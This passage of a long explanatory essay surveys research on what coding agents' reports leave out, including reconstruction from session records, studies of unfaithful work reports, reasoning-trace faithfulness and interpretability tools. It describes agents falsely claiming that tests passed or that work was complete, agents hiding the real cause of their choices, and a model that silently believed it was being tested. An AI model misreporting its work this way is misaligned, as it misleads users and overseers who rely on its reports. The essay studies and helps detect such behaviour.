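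Osmani's point also changes the calculation above, because many of the later readers will be agents. An agent can search hundreds of notes before it renames a function, using little of anyone's time. That removes the problem of documents nobody can find and makes it worth keeping notes too minor for a person to read. However, people still have to judge the decisions an agent passes on to them, and an agent that relies on an outdated note can repeat the mistake faster than a person would.

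Developers also document some of their knowledge unintentionally when they work with agents, because they have to type reasons that they used to pass on in the hallway. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, 49% of the prompts that asked for a new change and 65% of those that asked the agent to refine a change contained expert knowledge that the agent could not have found in the issue or its surroundings. For example, one developer explained that the project usually doesn't set an upper limit on a version number. A team that saves its conversations with agents will keep many remarks like this, but someone who needs one later still has to find it among hundreds of prompts.

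## How much can be worked out afterwards from the full record?

Few people will search hundreds of old prompts for one remark, but a language model can read a whole saved session and answer questions about what the agent did. If it could also answer questions about the agent's assumptions and reasons, nobody would have to write them down in advance.

CtxGap (Xu et al., October 2026) tested how much of an agent's work a model can reconstruct this way. The same model answered the same 4,799 questions from different versions of the record, ranging from the agent's reports alone to everything in the session.

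### How CtxGap works

The 37 tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues in open-source Python projects with hidden tests that check each fix. The agent received four instructions per task: investigate without changing any code, write a fix, run the tests and report the result, and assess the remaining risk. The researchers saved a checkpoint after each of the four stages. They then used a single model, HY4-preview, to make and grade the questions:

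1. The model read the full record up to the checkpoint and extracted facts about the work, such as a failed command, a decision or a remaining risk. It assigned each fact to one of ten categories and rated its importance from 1 to 3. Facts rated 1 were trivial details, and the researchers discarded them.
2. The model turned a sample of the remaining facts into questions and wrote a reference answer for each.
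3. In a new session, the model acted as a reader and answered each question three times from one version of the record, without seeing the reference answer.
4. The model then acted as a judge and compared each answer with the reference. A correct answer scored 1, a partly correct one 0.5, and a wrong answer or "unknown" 0.

The sample covered some categories more fully than others, so the researchers weighted each question by N/n, where N is the number of eligible facts in its category at that checkpoint and n is the number that became questions. They also dropped 56 of the original 4,855 questions. The reader scored zero on 54 of these even with the full record, and it could answer the other two from the task description alone.

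One question concerned a failed command in a task from the testing tool pytest. To compare its results with those of the original code, the agent ran a command that put the original files back and then crashed before any test ran. The agent then restored its changes from a backup and repeated the comparison. Its reports gave only the later results. In three attempts each, a reader with the full record always answered the question correctly, and a reader with the reports never did.

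### Accuracy with each version of the record

| What the reader had | Average length in characters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The latest report only | 2,565 | 23.9% |
| All the agent's reports | 6,564 | 52.0% |
| Reports, narration and command headers | 13,065 | 63.9% |
| Full terminal display | 25,477 | 73.6% |
| Everything except the reasoning trace | 107,388 | 89.0% |
| Everything | 167,389 | 92.7% |
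| No reader: the agent itself, when asked | – | 93.6% |

Narration means the short remarks an agent makes between actions. The terminal display is what a user could see by scrolling back through the session, and the software may shorten long outputs there. Someone who read the whole display would still know much less than the full record contains.

For the last row, Xu and colleagues copied the agent's session at each checkpoint and asked the copy the questions. The copy made no tool calls, and it did hardly better than an outside reader with the full record. That makes sense, because most of the information the agent has about its session is the text of that session.

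The reasoning traces took up about 60,000 characters on average and added only 3.7 percentage points. But 69% of the questions were about general facts, progress or failures, which often appear in tool outputs as well. Only 11% were about decisions, rejected options or assumptions, so the small overall gain doesn't show how much a reader needs the trace to answer questions about reasons.

The reports left out a lot even when the work succeeded. In the 30 tasks where the final fix passed the hidden tests, readers with the reports scored 57% on the questions from the last checkpoint, compared with 92% for readers with everything. At that checkpoint, the agent had just been told to assess the remaining risk. In one task from the web framework Django, it had found that with certain custom user accounts, changing a password on one device could cause a server error on another, but its reports didn't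 convey this.

The gap varied in size but appeared across different harnesses and models. The researchers repeated 12 tasks in three harnesses, and the gap between the reports and the full record was 39–49 points. When they used a DeepSeek model as the agent on the same 12 tasks, the gap was 53 points. When the same model wrote and graded its own questions about the original 37 sessions, the gap was 40 points, almost the same as in the main study. Two people graded a sample of the answers, and their scores implied nearly the same gap as the judge's.

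Some of the missing facts could affect what a supervisor does next. When Xu and colleagues gave a supervising model one fact missing from the reports, it changed its next instruction in 72% of cases, compared with 53% when they reminded it of something it could have learned from the reports. Agents then continued the work under either an instruction informed by the missing fact or a control instruction. The informed instruction led to better results in four of 14 comparisons and the control in none, but many of the tasks were already solved by then, so the test could show little about the final code. The researchers did not test human supervisors.

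### Decisions, rejected options and assumptions

CtxGap gives separate results for the categories closest to rationale and assumptions. The gap in this table is the difference between the agent's score and the score of a reader who has all the agent's reports.

| Category | Questions | Gap in points | Share of the gap judged "not conveyed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 298 | 32.9 | 67.8% |
| Rejected options | 120 | 64.3 | 73.0% |
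| Assumptions | 102 | 38.4 | 73.2% |
| All ten categories | 4,799 | 41.6 | 71.1% |

Reports were a particularly poor source for rejected options. The reader scored 64.3 points below the agent on those questions, so it got at most 36% of them right. An agent reporting on a finished task has little reason to mention the options it rejected.

The 73.2% in the last column is a share of what the reader missed, not of all assumptions, and it is based on a model's judgment. Xu and colleagues had two people check 195 of the missed facts from all categories. After weighting, one annotator estimated that the reports didn't mention the fact at all in 42% of the gap, and mentioned it with too little detail to answer the question in 55%. The other annotator's estimates were 34% and 59%. An agent that reported it had "left the amounts as they were", for example, would have mentioned the relevant choice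 in the payment adapter but not the unit that the choice depends on.

For 99 facts that the reports had mentioned too vaguely, adding another mention had no measurable effect on accuracy. Adding evidence from the record raised accuracy by 19 points more than adding a mention did. However, the researchers could see the reference answers when they selected this evidence, and some of it shared a lot of wording with those answers. Excluding the cases with shared wording reduced the advantage to 14 points.

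### Could the agent write a better report?

Xu and colleagues also tried adding different summaries to the agent's reports, using 30 tasks they had set aside for this purpose. The last column covers facts that the original reports omitted and that a reader could not infer from them.

| Summary added to the reports | Median length in characters | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy on omitted facts |
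|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.2% | 1.7% |
| Ordinary summary of progress | 1,573 | 51.8% | 3.1% |
| Summary with a fixed structure | 3,184 | 59.7% | 28.1% |
| Summary targeted at common gaps | 5,694 | 68.6% | 60.2% |
| Targeted summary with a length limit | 1,461 | 56.4% | 11.0% |

An ordinary summary barely helped, so asking an agent to sum up its progress is not a good way to learn what its reports left out. The targeted summary did much better but was more than three times as long. When it was held to about the same length limit as the ordinary summary, it lost most of its advantage.

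The researchers then had the reports rewritten from scratch at roughly their original length by a writer who could see the full record, including the reasoning trace. Accuracy rose from 67% to 75%, so the original reports could have conveyed more in the same space. Telling the writer which categories to cover made no clear difference at that length, with accuracy at 76%.

The targeted summaries covered failures, facts, progress and the state of the environment, because those categories accounted for most of the missing information in the tasks used for development. They did not target decisions, rejected options or assumptions. In the main set of tasks, an ordinary summary left the gap for these three almost unchanged. The tests therefore don't show how well a report would do if the agent had to list its assumptions and rejected options.

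### Facts that never entered the record

The 92.7% is a score on questions that a model wrote after reading the full record. In the payment example, if the agent never thought about units, the session would contain no text about them. The model that extracts facts would probably find nothing about cents, so there would be no question about them. A session could therefore contain many unnoticed assumptions without lowering the score.

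A simple formula separates what CtxGap measures from what a user wants to know. Let *q* be the share of an agent's reasons that the record contains, *a* the probability that a reader correctly recovers a reason that it contains, and *g* the probability that a reader correctly guesses one that it doesn't. The share of reasons the reader gets right is then

qa + (1 − q)g

CtxGap estimates *a*, the share of recorded facts that a reader recovers, for facts of all kinds and not only reasons. It does not estimate *q*, the share of facts that are in the record at all. Studies of human projects suggest that *q* can be low. Sun and colleagues searched the commit messages, code comments, issue reports and review discussions for 63 changes. They found the need for the change in 34 cases, alternatives in nine and constraints in none. If *q* is 34/63 and *a* is 0.927, a reader who never guesses recovers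 the need for half of the changes. Finding every recorded need would raise that to only 54%.

That is only an illustration, because the two numbers come from different kinds of work. Agents may put more of their reasons into text than people do, since a reasoning trace can run to tens of thousands of characters. Some human changes may also have had no alternatives worth recording. Even the companies and communities that build coding agents often leave their reasons out. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Paixão, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) examined changes to the instructions that four open-source agents send to their models, and found a direct explanation of the motive for only 48% of the changes.

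CtxGap also doesn't test the mechanical log (tool calls, outputs and diffs) on its own. The version without the reasoning trace still contains the agent's reports and narration, so some of its 89.0% may come from the agent's own explanations. The results refute the strong form of the claim for the full record, at least for facts the record contains. They don't show how much a reader could infer about assumptions and reasons from the mechanical log alone.

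### Explanations made on request

People using the design-rationale notations of the 1970s and 1980s wrote down their reasons so that others could look them up later. Gruber and Russell (1995), in *Generative Design Rationale*, call this approach "record and replay" and argue that it may not be adequate. They propose that software construct explanations on request, using background knowledge and information it captured during the design work.

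*Design Rationale Capture as Knowledge Acquisition* (Gruber, Baudin and colleagues, 1991) describes several ways to do this. In Gruber's proposal, a designer documents a device by simulating it doing its job under the expected conditions. Because the software generates its explanations from the models behind the simulation, it can answer questions that the designer didn't foresee, such as what would happen if the conditions changed slightly. This addresses the weakness that Naur saw in documents, at least for questions about how the device behaves. But somebody must first build the engineering models, which Gruber considered the main technological bottleneck.

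Questioning an agent about its work is similar, but nobody has to build a formal model. The session supplies the recorded information, and the language model supplies the background knowledge. CtxGap suggests that for facts in the record, it hardly matters whether the user reopens the session or gives the saved record to another model.

However, an explanation on request depends on the reader thinking of the question, just as written rationale depends on the writer foreseeing it. The model that wrote the CtxGap questions had read the full record, so it could ask about a crashed command that the reports never mentioned. A user who had read only the reports would have no reason to ask about it. Users can partly avoid this problem by asking broad questions, such as "What did you assume without checking?", but CtxGap tested only specific ones.

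Once the session is gone, the user loses the reasoning trace, command outputs and any failed attempts that left no change in the files. Some of this can be missing even from a saved session. For instance, another company's model could not read the encrypted part of the reasoning in a Codex session.

In the payment example, another agent could still open the data models and find out whether billing and orders store cents, which may be all the user needs. But it could not find out whether the first agent had checked this. If someone has changed the data models since then, it might not even find out what the first agent would have seen.

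### How well do models infer reasons from what remains?

Several studies have tested language models on the material that usually remains after a session ends. In *Can LLMs Extract Architectural Design Decisions from Source Code Commits?*, Karan, Dhar and colleagues (2026) gave four models the commit message and diff for 30 changes to the data systems Cassandra, Hadoop and Tajo. The models had to state the design decision behind each change, and the researchers compared their answers with what the developers had written. One researcher also read all 60 answers by the best model, Gemini 3 Pro.

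Many of these answers described the change but not the reason for it. For a change in Hadoop, the model listed the classes involved without mentioning the locking problem that prompted it. Showing the model examples of other decisions made its answers shorter, but they still lacked reasons. Karan and colleagues attribute this to the input and expect the problem to persist as models improve.

The study is weaker evidence for that than it may seem. Its examples gave decisions without reasons, so they may have taught the model to leave reasons out. The researchers also didn't report how many answers lacked a reason. In one case, the model listed several changes to how Cassandra writes its log but didn't say they were meant to make it faster. An expert might well have guessed that purpose from the same diff. But the count by Sun and colleagues supports the view that commits are a poor source,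 because the commit messages gave the need for only ten of the 63 changes and never mentioned alternatives.

With issue reports and discussions, a model has more to work with, but it also has more opportunities to mistake something else for a reason. Sun and colleagues built a tool called Argus, which uses OpenAI's o4-mini model to find sentences about a change's goal, need and alternatives and then summarize them. They tested it on 50 changes:

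| Type of information | Sentences picked by Argus that were correct | Correct sentences that Argus found | Changes for which Argus wrote a summary without any basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 76.6% | 95.5% | 2 of 50 |
| Need | 39.2% | 91.1% | 9 of 33 |
| Alternatives | 15.4% | 80.0% | 9 of 14 |

Argus rarely missed a recorded reason, but it often produced one where the annotators had found none. In a discussion about the Spring Boot framework, a developer described "another option", and Argus labeled it as an alternative the team had not used, although the team had adopted it.

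Twelve Java programmers tried Argus's summaries and found them useful for understanding unfamiliar changes. But people who don't know a change's history can't easily tell which of the supposed alternatives to it anyone considered.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, had five models produce arguments for 100 decisions from Stack Overflow and GitHub. The models produced 63–72% of the arguments that human experts had given, depending on the method, but only 27–28% of the models' arguments matched one from the experts. The researchers judged another 64–69% helpful, though no expert had given them, and only 2–3% potentially misleading. All five models are old; the best known is the 2023 version of GPT-4. A newer model would probably give better arguments, but not necessarily the ones the experts had in mind.

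### Plausible reasons and actual reasons

In the results of Zhou and colleagues, more than 90% of the models' output would be of some value to someone choosing a design, who can use any sound argument. But someone who wants to know why a team made its choice would find evidence in the experts' own words for only about a quarter of the arguments. The experts may have had other reasons that they didn't write down, but nobody can tell from the models' answers what those were.

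In the paper by Gruber and colleagues, Catherine Baudin and Jody Gevins of NASA's Ames Research Center explain when this difference matters. If a designer inserts a bearing to reduce friction between two parts, any expert can work out the reason at any time. But if the designer chose one type of component because the other was out of stock that day, the reason would be hard to recover two years later. An expert would probably suggest some technical advantage, which might be real but have played no part in the choice.

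Baudin and Gevins describe software that tries to infer a designer's reasons for a choice. It compares the alternatives, identifies the requirements that could explain the choice, and asks the designer to confirm or correct the explanation. The designer can add a criterion that the software didn't know about, such as which parts were in stock. A model that explains an old commit usually can't check its explanation with whoever made the commit.

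The payment adapter has the same problem. From the diff alone, a model could offer several good arguments for it, such as protecting outside programs, and a developer deciding whether to keep it can weigh them without knowing the agent's reasons. But a user who wants to know whether the agent considered the outside programs at all needs evidence from the session, such as a search for those programs or a passage in the reasoning trace, though the trace may not state the agent's real reasons.

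A model without such evidence should answer "unknown", but CtxGap scores that as zero, the same as a wrong answer. A wrong answer can be much worse for a user, because a convincing explanation may keep them from checking a unit they would otherwise know was uncertain. When readers had only the reports, wrong answers accounted for 11% of the facts they missed. The figure for assumptions was 18%, although it comes from only 48 missed facts.

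## Can an agent's own account of these matters be believed?

An agent's answers about its own work can be as convincing, and as wrong, as any other model's. Several large studies have compared agents' reports with logs of the same sessions to measure how often agents misstate what they did. Whether agents state their real reasons is harder to test, and the evidence on that comes from different experiments.

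### How much of the work do reports mention?

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' real work with coding agents. They split each final report into separate claims and matched each claim to at most one action in the log. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions.

That figure is not as bad as it sounds. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Each claim could match only one action, so a four-claim report on a 59-action session could not score above 7%. A claim like "I updated the tests" may cover five edits but would match only one of them. Few users want a report to list every file the agent opened.

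Of the 20,641 claims, 63% were about an action and 32% about an outcome, such as "the bug is fixed". Only 5.3% were about something the agent had not done, or about one claim for every five reports. Some of those were assurances, like "I did not modify the config", rather than admissions of missing work. The study didn't measure how much the agents had left undone, so it can't show how many omissions they failed to report. The experiments by Smyth and colleagues, in which most reports on incomplete reviews were misleading, are better evidence on that point.

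### Do reports drift toward the plan?

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also looked for a subtler fault. An agent that changes course halfway might describe the work it had planned instead of the work it did. To measure this, they turned the plan (P), the log (L) and the report (R) into sequences of six types of action, including READ, WRITE and EXECUTE. LCS(X, Y) is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both X and Y in the same order, with gaps allowed. Two scores use it:

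divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

drift = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

Here |P| and |R| are the numbers of steps in the plan and the report. Divergence is 0 if the agent carried out the whole plan in order, and 1 if it carried out none of it. Drift is positive if the report fits the plan better than it fits the log.

Suppose an agent plans to read the code, edit it and run the tests. It reads, edits and reads again, but never runs the tests. It then reports, "I edited the code and ran the tests". Both reported steps are in the plan, but only one is in the log, so drift is 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5. Divergence is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

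In the 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a report, the median drift was zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the work. But drift increased as the work diverged from the plan (rank correlation 0.55), and in the sessions that diverged furthest, the typical report resembled the abandoned plan more than the log.

Part of this correlation follows from the definitions. If the agent carried out the whole plan in order, then every step that the report shares with the plan is also in the log, and drift cannot be above zero. More generally, drift can never exceed divergence × |P| / |R|, so the highest possible score rises with divergence, whatever the agents write. This limit makes positive scores possible at high divergence but not inevitable, so it doesn't explain the typical result in those sessions. The scores are also crude, because editing billing and editing orders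 both count as WRITE. Still, a user who knows that an agent changed its plan has some reason to check the report more carefully.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure false claims, but failed. When simple rules couldn't match a claim to the log, a language model judged whether the log supported it. The researchers checked 99 of these judgments by hand. The model had judged 66 of the claims to be supported, but the researchers found support for only 36. The two sets of judgments agreed on 56% of the claims, with a kappa of 0.185, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers published the model's overall figure of 35% of claims unsupported, but drew no conclusion from it.

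In most of the disagreements, the model accepted a claim that the hand check rejected. One such claim was "All tests pass", from a session where the agent had searched the test files but never run them. Another was "Created PR #117", which was rejected because the log of that session contains no command that creates a pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a project).

### How many reports contain false claims?

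In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) had one researcher compare 435 reports from SWE-chat with the records of the work, and another verify the results. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records could support. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%) and three or more in 57. Claims that the records could not settle didn't count as unfaithful, so the true share may be higher.

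They also studied 339 claims that agents admitted were false or unsupported after a user challenged them. Some claims fall into more than one row of the table.

| What was wrong with the claim | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It overstated how complete the work was | 110 | 32.4% |
| It promised behavior under conditions the code didn't handle | 71 | 20.9% |
| It treated an intermediate result as proof that something worked | 56 | 16.5% |
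| It misreported a number, an action or the result of a check | 45 | 13.3% |
| It gave a wrong or unsupported technical explanation | 42 | 12.4% |
| It credited work or evidence to the wrong source, object or version | 28 | 8.3% |

In one case, an agent overstated how much it had done. A user wanted a dropdown list of domains on a web page. The agent changed one form and reported "All changes are in place", but the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still had plain text fields. The message "I moved the services" in the payment library example also overstates what the agent had done.

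Another agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program the plugin had to work with. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. The 36 passing tests in the payment example also used a stand-in, so a claim that customers can now pay through version 4 would belong in the same row of the table.

The technical explanations in the table are about why software misbehaved, and no category covers false accounts of why the agent made a choice. This gap is to be expected because the claims are ones that users had challenged, and a user can see that a page still has text fields but can't see that a stated reason is wrong.

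*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covered more sessions, 20,574 from 1,639 projects, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.6% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by declaring success too early. This percentage is a share of objections, so it isn't comparable with the 37% of reports that Yang and colleagues found, and it excludes false claims that no developer noticed.

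Misreporting made up a growing share of complaints between February 2025 and April 2026, while complaints of all kinds became rarer relative to the number of messages. The growth may partly reflect developers' shift towards command-line agents, for which misreporting made up 27% of complaints, compared with 20% for agents in code editors. Within each group, the increase was not statistically significant.

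Agents rarely corrected themselves. Only 1,504 of the episodes ended with a visible resolution. In 91% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 3% it did so unprompted. Yang and colleagues found that users sent another 4.3 messages on average to deal with a false or unsupported report.

These studies are not independent. All three used sessions from SWE-chat, although Tang and colleagues took most of theirs from another source. Yang and colleagues also started from Tang and colleagues' annotations to find their admitted claims. The developers had all chosen to publish their sessions, so private company projects are missing.

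### Can software catch the false claims?

Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra. Given a report and the record of the session up to that point, it picks out the claims it can check and compares them with the record. Its instructions are based on the categories in the table. The researchers compared the detector with the same model told only to find any unfaithful claims in the report. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports.

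| | Unfaithful claims found | Alarms that were correct | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple instruction | 59.7% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Detector | 87.0% | 90.9% | 93.1% |

Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, one for unfaithful claims and one for faithful claims, each of which reflects both false alarms and misses. The detector raised some false alarms because it was too strict. In one case, an agent reported that installing packages had generated a file, as that command normally does, and the detector flagged the claim because no one had checked whether the file existed. The researchers caution that their annotations may contain some of the same errors as the detector's judgments.

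The detector is much better than the model that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had to abandon, but it examines only what a report contains. If the agent's message in the payment example had been "I moved billing and orders to version 4", it would have been true, and the detector would have had nothing to flag. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would favor reports that leave things out. A user who wants to find the missing changelog entry still has to start from the request.

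### Which statements can a user check?

Suppose the agent had ended its session with a better message: "I left the reports service on version 3 because its settings file marks it as retired. I took the amounts to be in cents." Here the agent reports an omission, a reason and an assumption, and the user can check some of these much more fully than others.

The user can easily confirm the omission in the reports service. They can also compare the request with the log and the files to check whether the agent has disclosed every omission. The changelog entry is missing too, and the message doesn't mention it.

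The user can test the assumption by opening the data models for billing and orders. If the services store dollars, the assumption is false, but the message was still useful because it showed the user where to look. The user cannot check whether the list of assumptions is complete, because nobody can list everything that the result depends on. A longer list may reassure the user more and still omit the assumption that matters.

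The reason is the hardest to check. If the settings file does mark the service as retired, leaving it alone was sensible, but that doesn't show that the agent did so for this reason. The agent might have forgotten the service and found the justification while writing the message.

The log can sometimes show that an agent's stated reason is false. An agent can't act on the contents of a file it never received, and none of the ten entries in the example records the agent opening a settings file. The stated reason is therefore false as an account of what happened, unless the standing instructions or one of the files the agent did read mentioned the retirement. If the log did contain an entry for the settings file, the reason would be possible but still unproven.

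To get further, someone has to change the supposed cause and run the agent again, or examine the activity inside the model.

### How well do people know their own reasons?

Psychologists have found that people often can't say what caused their own choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking passersby in a store to pick the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly whether it could have had an effect, virtually everyone said no.

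Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in such cases infer the cause of their choice rather than observe it. They draw on general ideas about why people choose things, and those ideas don't include position on a table. As evidence, Nisbett and Wilson cited experiments in which outsiders given only a description of the situation named much the same causes as the participants did. On this view, people are right about their reasons mainly when the real cause is also a plausible one.

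This claim is about causes, and Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a great deal about themselves that others don't, such as what they were paying attention to or what they planned to do. A designer may therefore remember correctly that she considered separate adapters and still be wrong about why she rejected them. The design records of the 1970s and 1980s share this weakness because they consist of what designers said about their own choices.

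Researchers can have a language model make the same choice as often as they like, with no memory of the earlier attempts, and can change one detail each time, which they cannot do with a person choosing stockings.

### Do models name what drove their answers?

Researchers call a reasoning trace faithful if it reflects how the model arrived at its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines a faithful trace more precisely as one through which the prompt influences the answer. If a misleading hint in the prompt changes the answer while the written reasoning stays nearly the same, the hint must have influenced the answer by another path.

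Tests with such hints go back to 2023. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), early studies found that models often gave the answer a hint suggested without mentioning the hint. Later work found that traces tend to be more faithful when a model needs the written reasoning to solve the problem. Models also often keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

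A more recent experiment is closer to the decisions that agents make. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) had GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 decide whether to inspect safety evidence before deploying a system, such as a fraud detector. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and canceling earned nothing. Inspecting the evidence usually deducted between 0 and 60 points. The models explained each decision in a few sentences, and in nearly all of these explanations they compared expected gains with expected losses.

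Let p be the probability of a problem and c the number of points deducted for inspecting. Suppose that every undetected problem causes a failure and that the model cancels whenever it finds a problem. Skipping the inspection then earns 100(1 − p) − 150p points on average, and inspecting earns 100(1 − p) − c, which is 150p − c more. If the deduction is 30 points, a model that maximizes its expected points should skip the inspection when p is 10% and inspect when p is 70%.

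The models behaved differently. Raising the probability from 10% to 70% changed how often they inspected by at most 21 percentage points. The severity of the possible problem had a much larger effect, although it didn't change the points. For example, o3 inspected in 15% of runs when the problem would be negligible and in 89% when it would be severe.

Tafveez then changed one factor in cases where a model had skipped the inspection, and ran the model again. Removing the cost reversed the decision in 91–100% of cases, depending on the model. Raising the probability to 70% reversed it in 9% of cases for o3, 19% for GPT-5.5, 30% for Sonnet 4.6 and 66% for Opus 4.8. Yet the models often cited probability. How the scenario presented the evidence could strongly affect close decisions, but the models mostly didn't mention it.

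Tafveez chose cases where a change was likely to matter, so the percentages show what can reverse a decision but not how often it does. A model that mentions probability isn't necessarily claiming that probability was decisive. But someone who predicted these models' decisions from their stated reasons would expect them to respond to probability far more than most of them did.

### Is the reasoning trace better than the final message?

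A reasoning trace can contain a cause that the final answer leaves out. *Lie to Me* (2026) compared traces with answers in tests that included hints. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93.0% of its traces and none of its answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the figures were 97.8% and 5.3%. The omission isn't always concealment, since answers are often short, but a user who sees only the final answer misses the acknowledgment either way.

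Such percentages depend on who or what decides whether a trace acknowledges a hint. In the same study, one automatic method rated 69.7% of the traces as faithful and another rated 82.6%.

Asking the model afterward may not reveal the cause. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted sentences into the reasoning of three models as if the models had written them. One of the 50 questions asked for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. For that question, the inserted text gave a reason to leave out Albert Einstein, whom the models otherwise named more than 99% of the time. Some reasons were plausible, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name, and others were extreme, such as hatred of humans.

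The insertions worked, and with an extreme reason the models gave the expected name in only 8–26% of their answers. The researchers then asked the models why the name was missing, and the table shows how often each one gave the inserted reason.

| Model | Extreme reason | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |

In other cases, the models gave explanations unrelated to the inserted text, for example that they had wanted a variety of scientific fields. An outsider might guess such reasons, as in the stockings experiment. At least some replies described the inserted text accurately, so it was still available to the models when they answered.

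The experiment differs from an agent's ordinary work because the researchers wrote the reasons themselves, and some, such as hatred for humans, are unlikely to be why an agent leaves a service on an old version. The result for plausible reasons is more relevant, and it varied widely between models. All three models date from 2025. The experiment also limits what CtxGap's result implies. A copy of the agent could answer 94% of questions about facts in its session, but recalling a session's text is different from identifying which part of it caused a choice.

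Traces may also be getting less useful. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model can conclude that an adapter is the best design without writing down its reasoning, the trace may contain no reason for the choice, true or false.

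### Testing a reason by running the agent again

The method that Tafveez used would also work for the payment adapter. Suppose the agent claims it wrote the adapter to protect outside programs that import `charge` from billing. The user could make a copy of the project with no sign of those programs, take the line about the public interface out of the request, and run the agent 20 times on the copy and 20 times on the original. If the agent writes an adapter in 18 of the runs on the original but only three on the copy, the outside programs influence its choice.

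If the numbers are 18 and 17, the result is harder to interpret. The outside programs may never have mattered, or the agent may have had two reasons, each sufficient on its own. For example, it might write an adapter both to protect outside programs and to make fewer edits. When the user removes the outside programs, the second reason remains and the agent still writes an adapter, so a true reason can fail this test.

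The user could deal with that by removing the reasons in every combination, but k possible reasons require 2^k versions of the project. With four reasons and 20 runs of each version, checking one sentence takes 320 runs. The user also has to think of each reason before testing it, and the agent's reason in the original session may still have been a different one. This may be worthwhile for a company that develops agents, or after a serious accident, but hardly anyone will do it for a four-line file.

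### Reading the model's internal activity

The remaining method is to look inside the model. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers called activations. Someone who has the model and the complete text of a session can recompute the activations from the moment the agent made its choice, so this method can apply to the original session, not only to new runs. Companies that make proprietary models have this access, but their users don't.

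*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into ordinary language. It consists of two language models. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other is trained to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both models when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the original activation.

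Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the tool to examine it and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Neither a log nor the model's own report would contain that kind of fact. The tool's training explicitly rewards descriptions only for being useful to the second model, not for being accurate, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings with other methods.

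A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, shows which concepts a model represents partway through its processing. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they describe the work as preliminary.

These tools are far from fully explaining a decision. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to fully understand the mechanisms inside models. According to Lindsey, by December 2026 it had shifted toward work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that investigations of unwanted behavior often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what drove its decisions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. Lindsey also argues that as written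 reasoning becomes a poorer guide, it is more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly.

Even a reliable translation of a model's activations would not show which ideas made the model act. Suppose a translation tool found the idea of outside programs in the agent's activations just before it wrote the adapter. The agent might have written the adapter even without that idea. To find out, a researcher would have to suppress the idea inside the model and see whether it still chose to write an adapter.

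## How can the missing information be recorded while the agent works?

The agent can write down its omissions, assumptions and reasons during the session, while it can still open a file or ask the user a question. This takes far less effort than running the agent hundreds of times or inspecting its activations, which hardly anyone will do to learn why it wrote a four-line adapter.

### Lists that give every requested item a status

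A task list helps with omissions because it creates an entry for work the agent hasn't done. The agent divides the request into items before it starts, then gives each item a status as it works. The harness can keep the session open until every item has a status.

Each item on the list needs more possible statuses than "done" and "not done". If the agent can also choose "partly done", "postponed", "blocked", "refused" or "unnecessary", and must give a reason for each of these, the user knows what to do next. The list needs no status for forgotten items, because having to fill in a blank line reminds the agent of the item, and it can usually go back and do it. In the payment library example, the list would have had one line for the reports service and another for the changelog.

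A status is still the agent's own claim, but a program can check part of it if the agent cites log entries. If the agent writes "Orders: done (entries 08 and 10)", the program can confirm that entry 08 records a change to a file in the orders service and entry 10 records a run of that service's tests, but not that the change is what the user wanted.

The list can also leave things out, because an agent that misreads the request writes the list from the same misreading. If it writes "move the services" as a single item, it can mark the item as done after moving two of them. Limits such as "keep the public interface unchanged" are easy to omit because they don't require any action. The list may also miss a team's unwritten habits, such as always updating the changelog. Linking every sentence of the request to at least one item partly helps. A program can then flag a sentence with no item, although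 it can't tell whether an item captures everything the sentence asks for. A user who reads the list before the work begins can also correct it.

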